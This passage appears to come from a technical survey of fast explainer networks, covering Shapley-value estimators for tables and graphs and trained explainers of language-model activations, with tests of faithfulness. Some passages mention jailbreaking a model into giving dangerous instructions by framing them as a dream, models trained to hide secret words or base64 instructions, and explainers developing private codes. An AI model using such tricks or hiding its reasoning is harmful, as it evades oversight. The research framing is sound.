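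The same concern also applies when a developer retrains the encoder. Wang and colleagues found that the original explainer did about as well as one updated for the new encoder, and much better than one trained from scratch for a single pass through the new data. However, one of the two datasets in this test contains ten ImageNet classes and the other contains cats and dogs, so the retrained encoders may have changed little. They claim transfer only to tasks within the range of the training images.

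### Freezing the explainer while the predictor adapts

When a new task has different classes, the features an explainer should highlight may also change. Peng studies graph classification where each new task has two classes and only five labelled graphs per class. The network, MSE-GNN, has an encoder, an explainer that scores every node between 0 and 1, and a predictor that classifies the graph from its nodes, weighted by those scores.

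Training follows MAML, with five gradient steps on the ten labelled graphs, except that the inner loop changes only the predictor's parameters:

θ′_predictor ← θ′_predictor − η ∇L

The encoder and explainer are trained in the outer loop, across many tasks, and stay frozen within each one. Ten graphs are enough to learn which patterns belong to which class, but an explainer trained on so few would easily overfit. The frozen explainer can still adapt to each task because it receives the average embedding of each class's labelled graphs as an extra input.

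Peng tested the explanations on synthetic graphs with planted patterns and on handwritten digits converted into graphs. Most of the benefit seems to come from meta-training in general. On the synthetic graphs, meta-training GREA, an existing self-explaining network, raised its AUC from 0.49 to 0.71, while MSE-GNN reached 0.72 with the same type of encoder.

Another meta-trained network, CAL, had the best accuracy on the digits with one type of encoder, 68.9% against 65.2% for MSE-GNN, but its explanation AUC was only 0.17. Peng's pictures of the explanations show that the AUC was low because CAL highlighted the background. The background also shows a digit's outline, so the explanations may well be faithful to a network that classifies digits by the space around them, despite the low AUC.

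MSE-GNN's explanations may also leave out nodes that affect its predictions. In the published formulas, the encoder processes the whole graph before the scores weight the nodes. After two or three layers, a highlighted node's vector contains information from neighbours with scores near zero, so the predictor can use those neighbours even though the explanation marks them as unimportant.

### Explaining a model from its predictions alone

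All these explainers have some access to the explained model, but an auditor may have only a table of applicants and the decisions a lender's model made about them. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) try to estimate Shapley values from such a table.

They build on TabPFN, a transformer that takes an entire dataset as its input and predicts labels for new rows without further training. It can do this because its developers trained it on a great many synthetic datasets. ExplainerPFN learns in the same way to output feature scores. Fonseca and Stoyanovich prepare each training example in three steps:

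1. Generate a dataset from a random network of causes and effects, choosing some variables as features and one as a yes-or-no label.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the label.
3. Compute the Shapley values of that network's predictions, exactly if there are few features and by sampling otherwise.

ExplainerPFN receives a table of features and predictions but not the network. For each feature of each row, it outputs a probability distribution over possible Shapley values, and training raises the probability of the correct one. The mean of this distribution is the feature's score in the explanation. ExplainerPFN is meta-trained on hundreds of thousands of synthetic datasets, and it reads the table instead of running an inner loop. A final correction rescales the scores and makes each row's scores add up to its prediction minus the average prediction.

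Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested ExplainerPFN on 11 real datasets by having it explain random forests, which combine many decision trees. The table gives the correlation between its explanations and the forests' Shapley values. For comparison, the table also includes a TabPFN given ten correct explanations from each forest.

| Dataset | Features | ExplainerPFN | TabPFN with ten explanations | Equal split (calculated) |
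|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Hepatitis | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Heart | 6 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Heart disease | 5 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Contraception | 5 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Annealing | 6 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Echocardiogram | 8 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Thyroid | 6 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Abalone | 7 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| German credit | 7 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
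| Flags | 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The last column is a rough baseline that is missing from the published comparison. It assumes no knowledge of the model and divides each prediction's distance from the average equally among the d features. If the true scores of different features are uncorrelated, these equal shares have a correlation of 1/√d with them. ExplainerPFN's rescaling step relies on the same assumption, which rarely holds exactly. ExplainerPFN does much better than the baseline on the banknotes but worse on four datasets, and its average of 0.44 is barely above the baseline's 0.41.

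On average, ExplainerPFN does about as well as TabPFN given six to eight correct explanations, so an auditor who can get ten should usually use those instead. With two examples, TabPFN's average correlation is only 0.03, although Fonseca and Stoyanovich write that explainers with as few as two can be highly accurate.

The results were similar when the explained models were neural networks, with correlations ranging from 0.06 to 0.88. Fonseca and Stoyanovich found that accuracy falls mainly as the number of features grows. Their results were also much more consistent on synthetic data than on real data, which suggests that their generator misses some of the structure of real tables.

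### Two models with the same predictions

Better training data cannot remove the main limitation, because a table of predictions doesn't determine which features a model uses. In the earlier example, two features were always equal, each was 0 or 1 half the time, and the model returned ten times the first. Consider a second model that returns ten times the second feature instead:

| Features | In the data? | First model | Second model |
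|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| (1, 0) | No | 10 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | No | 0 | 10 |

The models differ only on inputs that never occur. ExplainerPFN would receive the same table for both, so it would have to give them the same explanation. But under the marginal rule, the Shapley values for the input (1, 1) are (5, 0) for the first model and (0, 5) for the second. These pairs are 7.1 apart, so any single answer is off by at least 3.5 for one of the models.

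Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that different models can make identical predictions but have different Shapley values. They reply that ExplainerPFN doesn't try to recover the values of a particular model. They use a distinction that Hugh Chen and colleagues drew in 2020 between explanations *true to the model*, which show the features the model uses, and those *true to the data*, which show the features that carry the relevant information. They argue that only the second kind is possible without access to the model.

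This is a reasonable goal, and the conditional rule achieves it in the example. The rule never uses the two rows where the models differ, so it gives (2.5, 2.5) for both models.

ExplainerPFN, however, learns to output the *average* Shapley values over all the models in its training that would fit the table. If the two models in the example are equally common in training, the average under the marginal rule is also (2.5, 2.5). If four fifths of the fitting models resemble the first one, the average is (4, 1). The explanation then depends partly on how the researchers generated their synthetic data, which has nothing to do with the lender's model or its applicants. The paper defines Shapley values by the conditional rule, but standard SHAP software normally computes them by the marginal rule, so the training labels may well be marginal.

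Fonseca and Stoyanovich also write, too strongly, that all existing approaches, including the conditional one, need access to the model. Conditional values depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur, and FastSHAP's surrogate learns from such outputs. An auditor with enough recorded predictions could train a surrogate on them and compute its Shapley values. ExplainerPFN's practical advantage is that it needs no training on the new table, which matters most when the table is small.

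Some uses require more than an explanation that is true to the data. Suppose a lender's records contain a disability field and a benefit code that always matches it, and an auditor wants to know whether the model uses the disability field. The two fields could receive equal scores whether or not the model uses it, but a single query to the model with the fields set differently could answer the question. Fonseca and Stoyanovich recommend using ExplainerPFN to decide which cases to examine more closely and warn against treating its scores as proof of fairness.

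### Predicting and explaining together

The ambiguity disappears if the network being explained also produces the explanation, because training can then compare the two directly. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, do this with ShapPFN. Like TabPFN, it reads a table of labelled rows and predicts labels for new ones, but it computes each prediction as a sum:

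f(x) = base + Σ φⱼ(x)

The terms can have the right sum without being Shapley values. Each φⱼ depends on all the features, so the network could move credit from one feature to another without changing the prediction. In the two-feature game from the start, (6, 4), (10, 0) and (0, 10) all add up to 10.

Sena and Azevedo therefore add KernelSHAP's loss, computed on random subsets under the marginal rule, to the task loss. This is close to FastSHAP's training, except that the explainer and the explained model are the same network.

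The extra loss is essential for the explanations. On 14 datasets with few features, Sena and Azevedo compared ShapPFN's scores with those that KernelSHAP computed for the same network:

| | With the added loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced (R²) | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Rank correlation | 0.95 | 0.69 |

ShapPFN's average AUC for predicting labels was 0.848, the same as that of a similar network trained without the sum or the added loss. The full TabPFN scored 0.872 and a random forest 0.851. However, when Sena and Azevedo raised the weight on the added loss from 1 to 50 in tuning, AUC fell from 0.829 to 0.777 and the explanations also became less accurate.

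ShapPFN was trained on synthetic datasets with two to five features and compared with KernelSHAP only where KernelSHAP was practical to run. The accuracy of its explanations for tables with dozens of features is therefore unknown, although it predicts well on many of these tables.

ShapPFN can explain only its own predictions. An auditor could give it the lender's decisions as labels, and it would imitate the lender's model and explain the imitation accurately. But if the disability field and the benefit code always match, the auditor couldn't tell from those decisions whether the imitation uses the same one of the two as the lender's model.

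## Explainers trained to describe what happens inside language models

The explainers described so far output scores or selected features. Researchers can also train one language model to answer in words when asked questions about another.

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an *activation*, a vector of several thousand numbers that the later layers use. Researchers usually find out what an activation does by deleting part of the input or overwriting the activation, running the model again and comparing the outputs. A trained explainer is meant to give the same answer in one pass, without the experiment. Whether it does depends heavily on where its training answers came from.

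### Training answers measured by intervention

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took many of the explainer's training answers from real interventions. For *activation patching*, they gave the model being explained a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers. They then replaced the activation of one token, across a quarter of the layers, with an activation from the same prompt with Rome in place of Paris, and recorded whether the model's answer changed and to what. The explainer received the Paris prompt, the inserted activation and where it was inserted, but not the Rome prompt. It learned to write, for example, that the most likely output would change to Italy.

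For *input ablation*, the prompt is a multiple-choice question with a hint that names a randomly chosen answer. The explainer receives this text but no activations, and it predicts what the explained model would answer without the hint.

An answer counts as an exact match if it is right both about whether the output changes and about what the output is:

| Exact matches on new questions (%) | Explained by a trained copy of itself | Explained by the other model | Explained by itself, untrained |
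|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Patching, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Removing the hint, Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Removing the hint, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

In every row, the best explainer of a model is a copy of that model. Li, Guo and colleagues call this *privileged access*. Training changes only the copy, not the model being explained.

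The hint results also show that training can correct a false self-description. Removing the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer in two thirds of the test questions, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of them. However, an explainer of the same size as the explained model saves little computation, because predicting what happens without the hint takes about as much computation as running the explained model without it.

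### What the prompt alone gives away

Most of the explainer's accuracy doesn't depend on the inserted activation, although the patching results look like evidence that the explainer uses it. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained explainers without the activation, Qwen3-8B's exact matches on itself fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, which is still better than the 54.1% Llama-3.1-8B achieved when explaining Qwen with the activation. Llama's exact matches on itself fell from 48.6% to 45.2%, compared with 41.7% for Qwen explaining Llama. So without the activation, each model kept at least half of its advantage in explaining itself.

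This is probably because a copy can predict the explained model's normal answer. In about half of the cases, patching doesn't change that answer, so the correct explanation repeats it.

The location of the patch reveals more about the outcome. In the test data for Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the last token of the subject ("Paris") in the first quarter of the layers changed the answer in 449 of 478 cases. Replacing a token of "is the capital of" in the last quarter changed it in 22 of 370. A simple rule could ignore the activation and always predict the outcome that was more common in training for that kind of token and quarter of the layers. Based on the published counts, which may leave out some kinds of token, this rule would get an F1 score of about 74 for predicting whether the output changes. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.) The trained explainer scored 73.9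 without the activation and 77.5 with it, so the activation adds only a few points.

### Describing features

In this field, a *feature* of a language model is a direction in activation space that often responds to something recognizable, such as city names. Researchers find these directions with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. To describe a feature, they collect texts that activate it strongly and ask a language model what the texts have in common. Each description therefore requires running the studied model on many texts, so a trained explainer can save far more computation here than when it replaces a single patch.

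Li, Guo and colleagues trained explainers on existing descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's features. These descriptions are based on when a feature is active, not on how changing it affects the output, so an explainer trained on them learns only what a feature responds to.

A language model judged how well each new description matched the existing one. For whole activations, which have no existing description, a simulator predicted from the explanation where in a text the activation's direction would be strong. The second score is the correlation with where it was strong, times 100:

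| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Match with existing descriptions | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with pretrained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

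The table fits a simpler account than the self-knowledge that "privileged access" suggests. The same vector means different things in different models, so an explainer built from a different model first has to learn a translation. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained this translation in advance for the 70B model, its score on whole activations nearly tripled. The predecessor, whose activations are almost the same, did as well as the model itself. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B explained the base model's features much better than the base model did, with a match of 57.1 against 43.5.

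If the advantage comes mostly from a shared set of coordinates, other models should be able to acquire it. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) pursues this by aligning activations from several models with text and training one explainer to describe them all.

Starting from the explained model is still the better choice for a developer with few descriptions. When trained on descriptions of 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the total, Llama-3.1-8B (the explained model) reached 71% of its final match with the existing descriptions, while Qwen3-8B reached 35%.

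The existing descriptions are unreliable. Li, Guo and colleagues examined 100 explanations that the judge had scored zero. Only about 28 were clear mistakes by the explainer, and in over 40 cases the existing description was wrong or ambiguous. In the simulator test, the trained explainer's descriptions scored slightly higher than the ones it had learned from (45.1 against 43.3), perhaps because training averaged out some of the errors in those descriptions, as it does with noisy Shapley labels.

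### Training answers taken from text

Training answers can also be written by a language model rather than obtained from interventions. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained an explainer, which they call a decoder, to answer open questions about activations. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, a separate language model writes an instruction that gives the explained model some attribute or persona, along with a question and its answer. For example, the instruction might be to talk like a pirate, and the question might be how the assistant will speak. The explained model reads the instruction, and the decoder learns to answer the question from the resulting activations.

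The training answer matches the instruction, but nobody has checked whether it also describes the activations. If a model ignored the instruction, the training answer would stay the same. The conference abstract of *LatentQA* accordingly calls the data "pseudo-labeled".

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. Their explainer, the oracle, reads a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question. At each placeholder, they add an activation v from the explained model to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling it to the same length:

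h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v has length 2, v is multiplied by five. The oracle can then take vectors from different layers, or even differences between two activations, without further adjustment. It learns three tasks:

- answering the LatentQA questions about instructions;
- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive;
- predicting up to 20 tokens that come before or after the tokens whose activations it receives.

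Training took 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. The oracles also answered questions from seven classification datasets they had not trained on, where untrained models scored close to chance.

In all three tasks, the correct answer is a fact about the text, and none of them measures what the explained model does with an activation. Predicting the preceding tokens directly trains the oracle to recover the input.

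### Answering without the activations

An explainer that recovers the input can answer many questions from the recovered text and its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by comparing a LatentQA-style decoder with an ordinary model that received only the input text. They used questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both had an average accuracy of 0.64. On Ministral-8B, the text-only model scored 0.68 and the decoder 0.61.

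They then trained a network to reconstruct the input from the activations of one layer and gave its reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. This method's accuracy averages 0.64 over the six types of question, compared with 0.61 for the decoder on the same layer. The decoder may not work by reconstructing the input, but its accuracy on these questions is no evidence that it does anything more.

A better test needs facts that are in the explained model's weights but not in the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people, gave them prompts with only a person's name, and asked the decoder for the person's country, favorite food and four other facts:

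| What the explained model had learned | Decoder with activations | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that suit the name | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The same facts, shuffled between people | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Fantasy names and fantasy facts | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These are averages over the six facts. The decoder did well only when it could guess from the name. The last row is a very hard test because the decoder would have to produce made-up words it had never seen.

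They next taught the decoder itself a set of fantasy facts. It averaged 0.24 when the explained model had also learned these facts and 0.27 when the explained model knew nothing about them, although the two tests may not have used the same people. A faithful decoder would have had nothing to report in the second case. This decoder's correct answers came from its own memory, so a user would have credited the explained model with knowledge it didn't have.

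The failures on shuffled and fantasy facts are harder to interpret. A model that has read only a name may not have retrieved the person's favorite drink yet, in which case no explainer could find it in the activations. In the test where both models knew the facts, a linear classifier trained directly on the activations averaged only 0.25, about the same as the decoder.

### Secrets that are not in the text

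Karvonen and colleagues responded to this objection with their own version of the shuffled test. They trained the oracle only on activations from the original model, then applied it unchanged to a copy that had learned about 100 invented people. Accuracy on open models was about 5% without oracle training and about 14% with it. Random guessing among the answers would be right 3% to 5% of the time, because each answer typically applied to three to five of the 100 people. The trained oracle beat that rate, so it must have read something from the activations.

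They attribute the low accuracy partly to the explained models, which gave the right fact over 80% of the time when asked open-ended questions but were near chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. The oracle reached 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5, but adding more training tasks made no clear difference with that model.

A stronger control keeps the text the same and changes only the explained model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses groups of three models that read identical messages but hide different secret words. An explainer that only recovered the text would give the same answer for all three.

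Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on 20 models, each trained to give hints about one word without ever saying it. An explainer that always named the same one of the 20 words would be right 5% of the time. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines the models' internals. This is good evidence that the oracle reads activations, but a user who relied on it would be wrong about four times out of five.

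In another of their tests, the explained model receives a hidden instruction in base64, a standard way of writing text as a string of letters and digits. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that examines the model's internals. This test is less convincing because anyone who recovered the base64 string could decode it, although Karvonen and colleagues write that the prompt alone can't reveal any of the secrets.

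They acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrongly. Because it wasn't trained to express doubt, it usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence.

### Forcing answers through a list of concepts

An oracle's answer comes with nothing a user could check. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) therefore puts a bottleneck between the activations and the answer. For each token, an encoder picks the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts, and only these reach the decoder. The encoder isn't given the question, so it can't pick concepts to suit a particular answer.

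Huang and colleagues first train both the encoder and the decoder on web text, where the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens from the concepts active in the previous 16. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the explained model assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. They take the training answers from the model's behavior, keeping only conversations in which its replies to several questions consistently reflect the same assumption. These replies are stronger evidence about the model than an instruction it may have ignored, but they don't identify which activations cause the behavior.

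The training data covered 78 user attributes, and the test covered two others, gender and age. After enough training on web text, the decoder was about as accurate as a LatentQA decoder that saw the full activations.

Huang and colleagues also tested the decoder on unusual behavior. In one test, they tricked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into giving dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder identified the harmful action in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%, including showing Llama a transcript and asking it what had happened. The transcript method is only a weak control for what can be learned from the text alone, because a more capable reader might have recognized the trick.

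The best control in their experiments uses a message containing only "Hi." They add a vector for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans, to the explained model's activations and ask the decoder what the assistant is thinking about. The message gives no clue to the concept, yet the decoder names relevant concepts much more often than LatentQA or the explained model does.

The list of concepts is also meant to let users check surprising answers. When the model refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. But the description also included full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be just as active on harmless requests.

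Their evidence is better for a mistake in arithmetic. Llama often ranks 9.11 as greater than 9.9, and about 30% of the decoder's answers described the model as considering times and dates. Date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake. That intervention confirms the decoder's answer, which the active concepts alone could not do.

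### Rebuilding an activation from its description

*Natural language autoencoders* need no training answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the explained model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They train both with reinforcement learning to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural language autoencoders*, reports that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved.

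A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activation, but not that this information goes beyond the input text. A description that only repeated the input would be very effective, because the second model is a copy of the explained model and could produce nearly the same activation by processing the repeated text.

The training can also reward encoding, as it can when selectors and predictors learn together. Suppose the first model writes "French" for every text in a foreign language, and the second learns to read "French" as "any foreign language". The second model could then reconstruct the activation of a German poem well from a false description. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes this risk of private codes and adds that reconstruction may capture only the rough gist without testing individual claims.

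*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions contain false claims about the explained model's input, and that further training doesn't make them rarer. These errors were found because anyone can compare a description with the input. A false claim about what the model is planning or why it refused would be much harder to catch.

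## How to test whether a fast explainer is faithful

Feature scores are easier to check than written descriptions because they imply what should happen when the input changes. But every available test misses some faults, so a developer can run the five tests below in order. Each checks for faults that the earlier ones can miss.

### 1. Compare with reference explanations

The developer takes inputs that the explainer network did not see in training, computes a reference explanation for each with a slow method, and measures how far the network's scores are from it. This detects estimation errors.

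The average distance can hide serious failures. Suppose the squared error is 0.002 on 990 of 1,000 inputs and 0.8 on the other ten. The mean is about 0.01, which looks harmless. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) states the general rule that a limit on the worst-case error also limits the average error, but the reverse does not hold. The developer should therefore also report the error on the worst 1% of inputs and describe what those inputs have in common.

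A random sample may not include the bad cases. If the network fails on 1% of inputs, a sample of 100 will contain no failures 37% of the time. If it fails on one input in a thousand, the developer needs about 3,000 references for a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Since references are slow to compute, it makes sense to draw extra inputs from small groups, such as a bank's oldest applicants. *Selective Explanations* (2024) describes a method that predicts which inputs an explainer network will explain badly, then runs the explained model additional times on those inputs. In experiments with language models and tabular classifiers, the method improved the worst explanations. The same predictions could help a developer choose which inputs to test.

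Reference explanations have errors too. Computing some of them twice with different random seeds shows how much they vary, and the test can't reliably detect errors in the fast explainer that are smaller than this variation.

A small distance means that the network estimates its target well, but the target may be the wrong one. In the earlier example, where the second feature always copies the first, the Shapley values are (2.5, 2.5) under the conditional rule and (5, 0) under the marginal rule. A network that outputs (2.6, 2.4) is 0.14 away from the first pair and 3.4 away from the second. More training could remove the 0.14, but the developer would have to change the value function to remove the 3.4. Reporting both distances separates estimation error from the effect of the choice of target. If the network learned from a surrogate, at least some of the references should come from the explained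 model, because references based on the surrogate share its errors.

### 2. Remove or keep the top-ranked features

Exact Shapley values take too much computation for images, so researchers test the ranking of features directly. For a *deletion curve*, they remove features from most to least important and record the model's output after each step. For an *insertion curve*, they start with all features removed and add them back in the same order. If the top-ranked features matter, the output should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so a good ranking has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

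The two curves can favor different rankings. Consider again the loan model whose output is 0.3 for a good income plus 0.7 for a guarantor or a large deposit, and an applicant who has all three. The areas here are averages over the three steps:

| Ranking | Output as features are removed | Deletion area | Output as features are added | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, deposit, income | 1.0, 0.3, 0 | 0.43 | 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.80 |
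| Guarantor, income, deposit | 1.0, 0.7, 0 | 0.57 | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |

Lowering the output quickly requires removing both the guarantor and the deposit, since either can replace the other. Raising it quickly works best by adding only one of them and then income. The Shapley values are 0.35 for the guarantor, 0.35 for the deposit and 0.30 for income, which agrees with the removal order, so even an explainer that computed them exactly would score worse on insertion than the other order.

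The result also depends on what replaces a removed feature, since the output may fall only because the altered image is unlike the classifier's training images. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods on both curves is highly sensitive to the replacement. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, compared their explainer network, Ra-NEM, with RISE, which scores pixels by running the model on many randomly masked images. They scored each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area. On the ConvNeXt classifier, Ra-NEM's lead over RISE was 0.199 when zeros replaced the missing pixels and 0.063 when a blurred version of the image did.

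One remedy is an evaluator trained on random subsets of the input, like EVAL-X. For their image experiments, Jethani and colleagues trained one to predict the explained model's output. They then took 1,000 images, divided each into 14 by 14 regions, and removed or added the regions in order of importance. At each step they recorded how often the evaluator still gave the class that the explained model had predicted for the whole image. They call the resulting areas exclusion and inclusion:

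| | CIFAR-10: exclusion (lower is better) | CIFAR-10: inclusion (higher is better) | Imagenette: exclusion | Imagenette: inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

CIFAR-10 contains small images, and Imagenette contains photographs from ten ImageNet classes. KernelSHAP-S uses the same kind of surrogate as FastSHAP, while plain KernelSHAP replaces missing regions with zeros. The margins of error are about 0.01.

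On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP beats KernelSHAP-S by 0.12 on exclusion, where lower is better, but trails it by 0.08 on inclusion. On Imagenette, it ties with GradCAM on exclusion and again trails KernelSHAP-S on inclusion. Jethani and colleagues call FastSHAP the most versatile method because it does well on both measures. The CIFAR-10 results support this, since inclusion minus exclusion is 0.36 for FastSHAP and 0.32 for KernelSHAP-S.

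The table is weaker evidence that FastSHAP estimates Shapley values accurately. FastSHAP and KernelSHAP-S estimate the same values, so their scores would match if both were exact. The scores differ, so at least one method must be quite inaccurate, but we can't tell which from the curves. KernelSHAP-S ran with its default settings and produced noisy maps, yet it has the best inclusion scores. This may be because noise scatters its top regions across the image, which gives the evaluator a rough view of the whole object. That would fit the finding in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) that insertion tends to favor broader maps and ranks methods differently from deletion.

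The choice of value function matters about as much as the choice of explainer. KernelSHAP and KernelSHAP-S use the same estimator, but on CIFAR-10 the surrogate in KernelSHAP-S improves exclusion by 0.10 and inclusion by 0.08. Part of this improvement may be because the evaluation favors the surrogate, since Jethani and colleagues trained the evaluator in nearly the same way.

Like EVAL-X, the evaluator was trained on almost no small selections. It is therefore least reliable on images that show only the top five or ten regions, which is where the curves matter most.

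Even with a perfect evaluator, this test checks only the order of the features, so doubling every score would not change the result. The evaluator can also predict the output from a region that the explained model ignores, and it can miss some cases of encoding.

### 3. Change the explained model

Developers often retrain a deployed model on new data. FastSHAP's network receives only an input and a class, so it returns the same raw scores even after the explained model changes. If a lender retrains its loan model to use income instead of postcode, the old explainer network will still attribute decisions to postcode, with no sign that it is out of date.

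The correction that makes FastSHAP's scores add up can even make outdated scores look right. Suppose that an applicant's output used to be 0.6 above the base level, entirely because of postcode, so the network learned the scores 0.6 for postcode and 0 for income. After the update, the output is 0.2 above the base level, entirely because of income. If the correction uses the new model's outputs, it subtracts 0.2 from each score:

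| | Postcode | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw scores | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| After the correction | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct scores | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The developer should therefore record the gap before correcting it, because a sudden increase after a model update is a sign, without any extra test, that the explainer may be out of date. If the correction uses an old surrogate instead of the current model, the sum will match the old model's output, and the developer can detect the same problem by comparing that sum with the current prediction. But a small gap does not prove that the explainer is up to date. If income and postcode lead to the same decision for nine applicants in ten, a model can switch from one to the other while most outputs and gaps stay the same.

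The reliable test is to compute new reference explanations after each update and repeat the first comparison. A simple safeguard is to store the exact version of the explained model with the explainer and refuse to explain any other version. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues acknowledge in *Learn to Rank* (2026) that their explainer network, AHA, needs retraining for each new model.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a related check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). It replaces the explained model's trained weights with random ones and measures how much the explanations change. If they hardly change, they can't depend much on what the model has learned. The test suits explainers that query the model for every explanation. With an explainer network, the test result depends mainly on what the network receives as input.

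An explainer network that sees only the image automatically fails a test that randomizes the model, even if it was perfectly faithful to the original model. A fairer test trains a second explainer on the randomized model and compares the two explainers' outputs.

A network that takes the explained model's activations as input, as Ra-NEM does, passes the randomization test almost automatically. Møller and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.051 between Ra-NEM's explanations before and after the model's weights were randomized. They conclude that Ra-NEM depends on how the model works and has not learned a shortcut such as outlining the main object. But random weights scramble the activations, so the explanations would change even if Ra-NEM had learned only to outline objects. Møller and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since Ra-NEM never receives the image directly. For the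 same reason, its explanations would change after the explained model was retrained, but the new ones would not necessarily be right.

A more informative test is to swap in another trained model that is about as accurate but relies on different features. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they ran TVE with the wrong classifier, which revealed a weakness that random weights would not have shown.

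### 4. Use shifted data and planted dependences

An explainer network can pass the first three tests and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Madsen and colleagues (2024) warn that this can happen even when the training method prevents encoding. A developer can check for this failure by repeating the comparison with reference explanations on data from another hospital, a later year or a different camera.

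Reference explanations are essential when testing on new data because the explained model may also behave differently there. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (2023) found that Grad-CAM explanations got worse on shifted images, sometimes highlighting background such as tree branches even though the prediction was correct. Two training methods designed to help models handle shifted data made the explanations less robust than ordinary training did. Amortization was not the cause, because Grad-CAM computes each explanation from the model's own gradients. If a fast explainer and the reference both highlight branches, the model may be relying on them, but if only the fast explainer does, the explainer is probably wrong.

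With AHA, a possible remedy is to train the explainer for a few more steps on just the image to be explained. Schinagl and colleagues recommend this for inputs that differ from the training data, but their main results for it come from ordinary ImageNet validation images.

One way to test an explainer against a known answer is to build a dependence into the model. This is safer than planting a pattern in the data, which the model may ignore, as with the planted motifs in graph datasets. For example, a developer can wrap a finished image classifier in a rule that outputs "dog" whenever a small watermark appears in the corner and otherwise runs the classifier as usual. When the watermark is visible, nothing else in the image affects the output. The developer then trains an explainer on the wrapped model and checks how often the corner gets the highest score for "dog" in watermarked images.

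The test should vary how often the watermark appears, perhaps from one training image in ten to one in a thousand, because rare inputs barely affect an explainer network's average loss. The frequency at which the explainer starts to miss the watermark gives a rough idea of how rare a dependence has to be before fast explanations leave it out.

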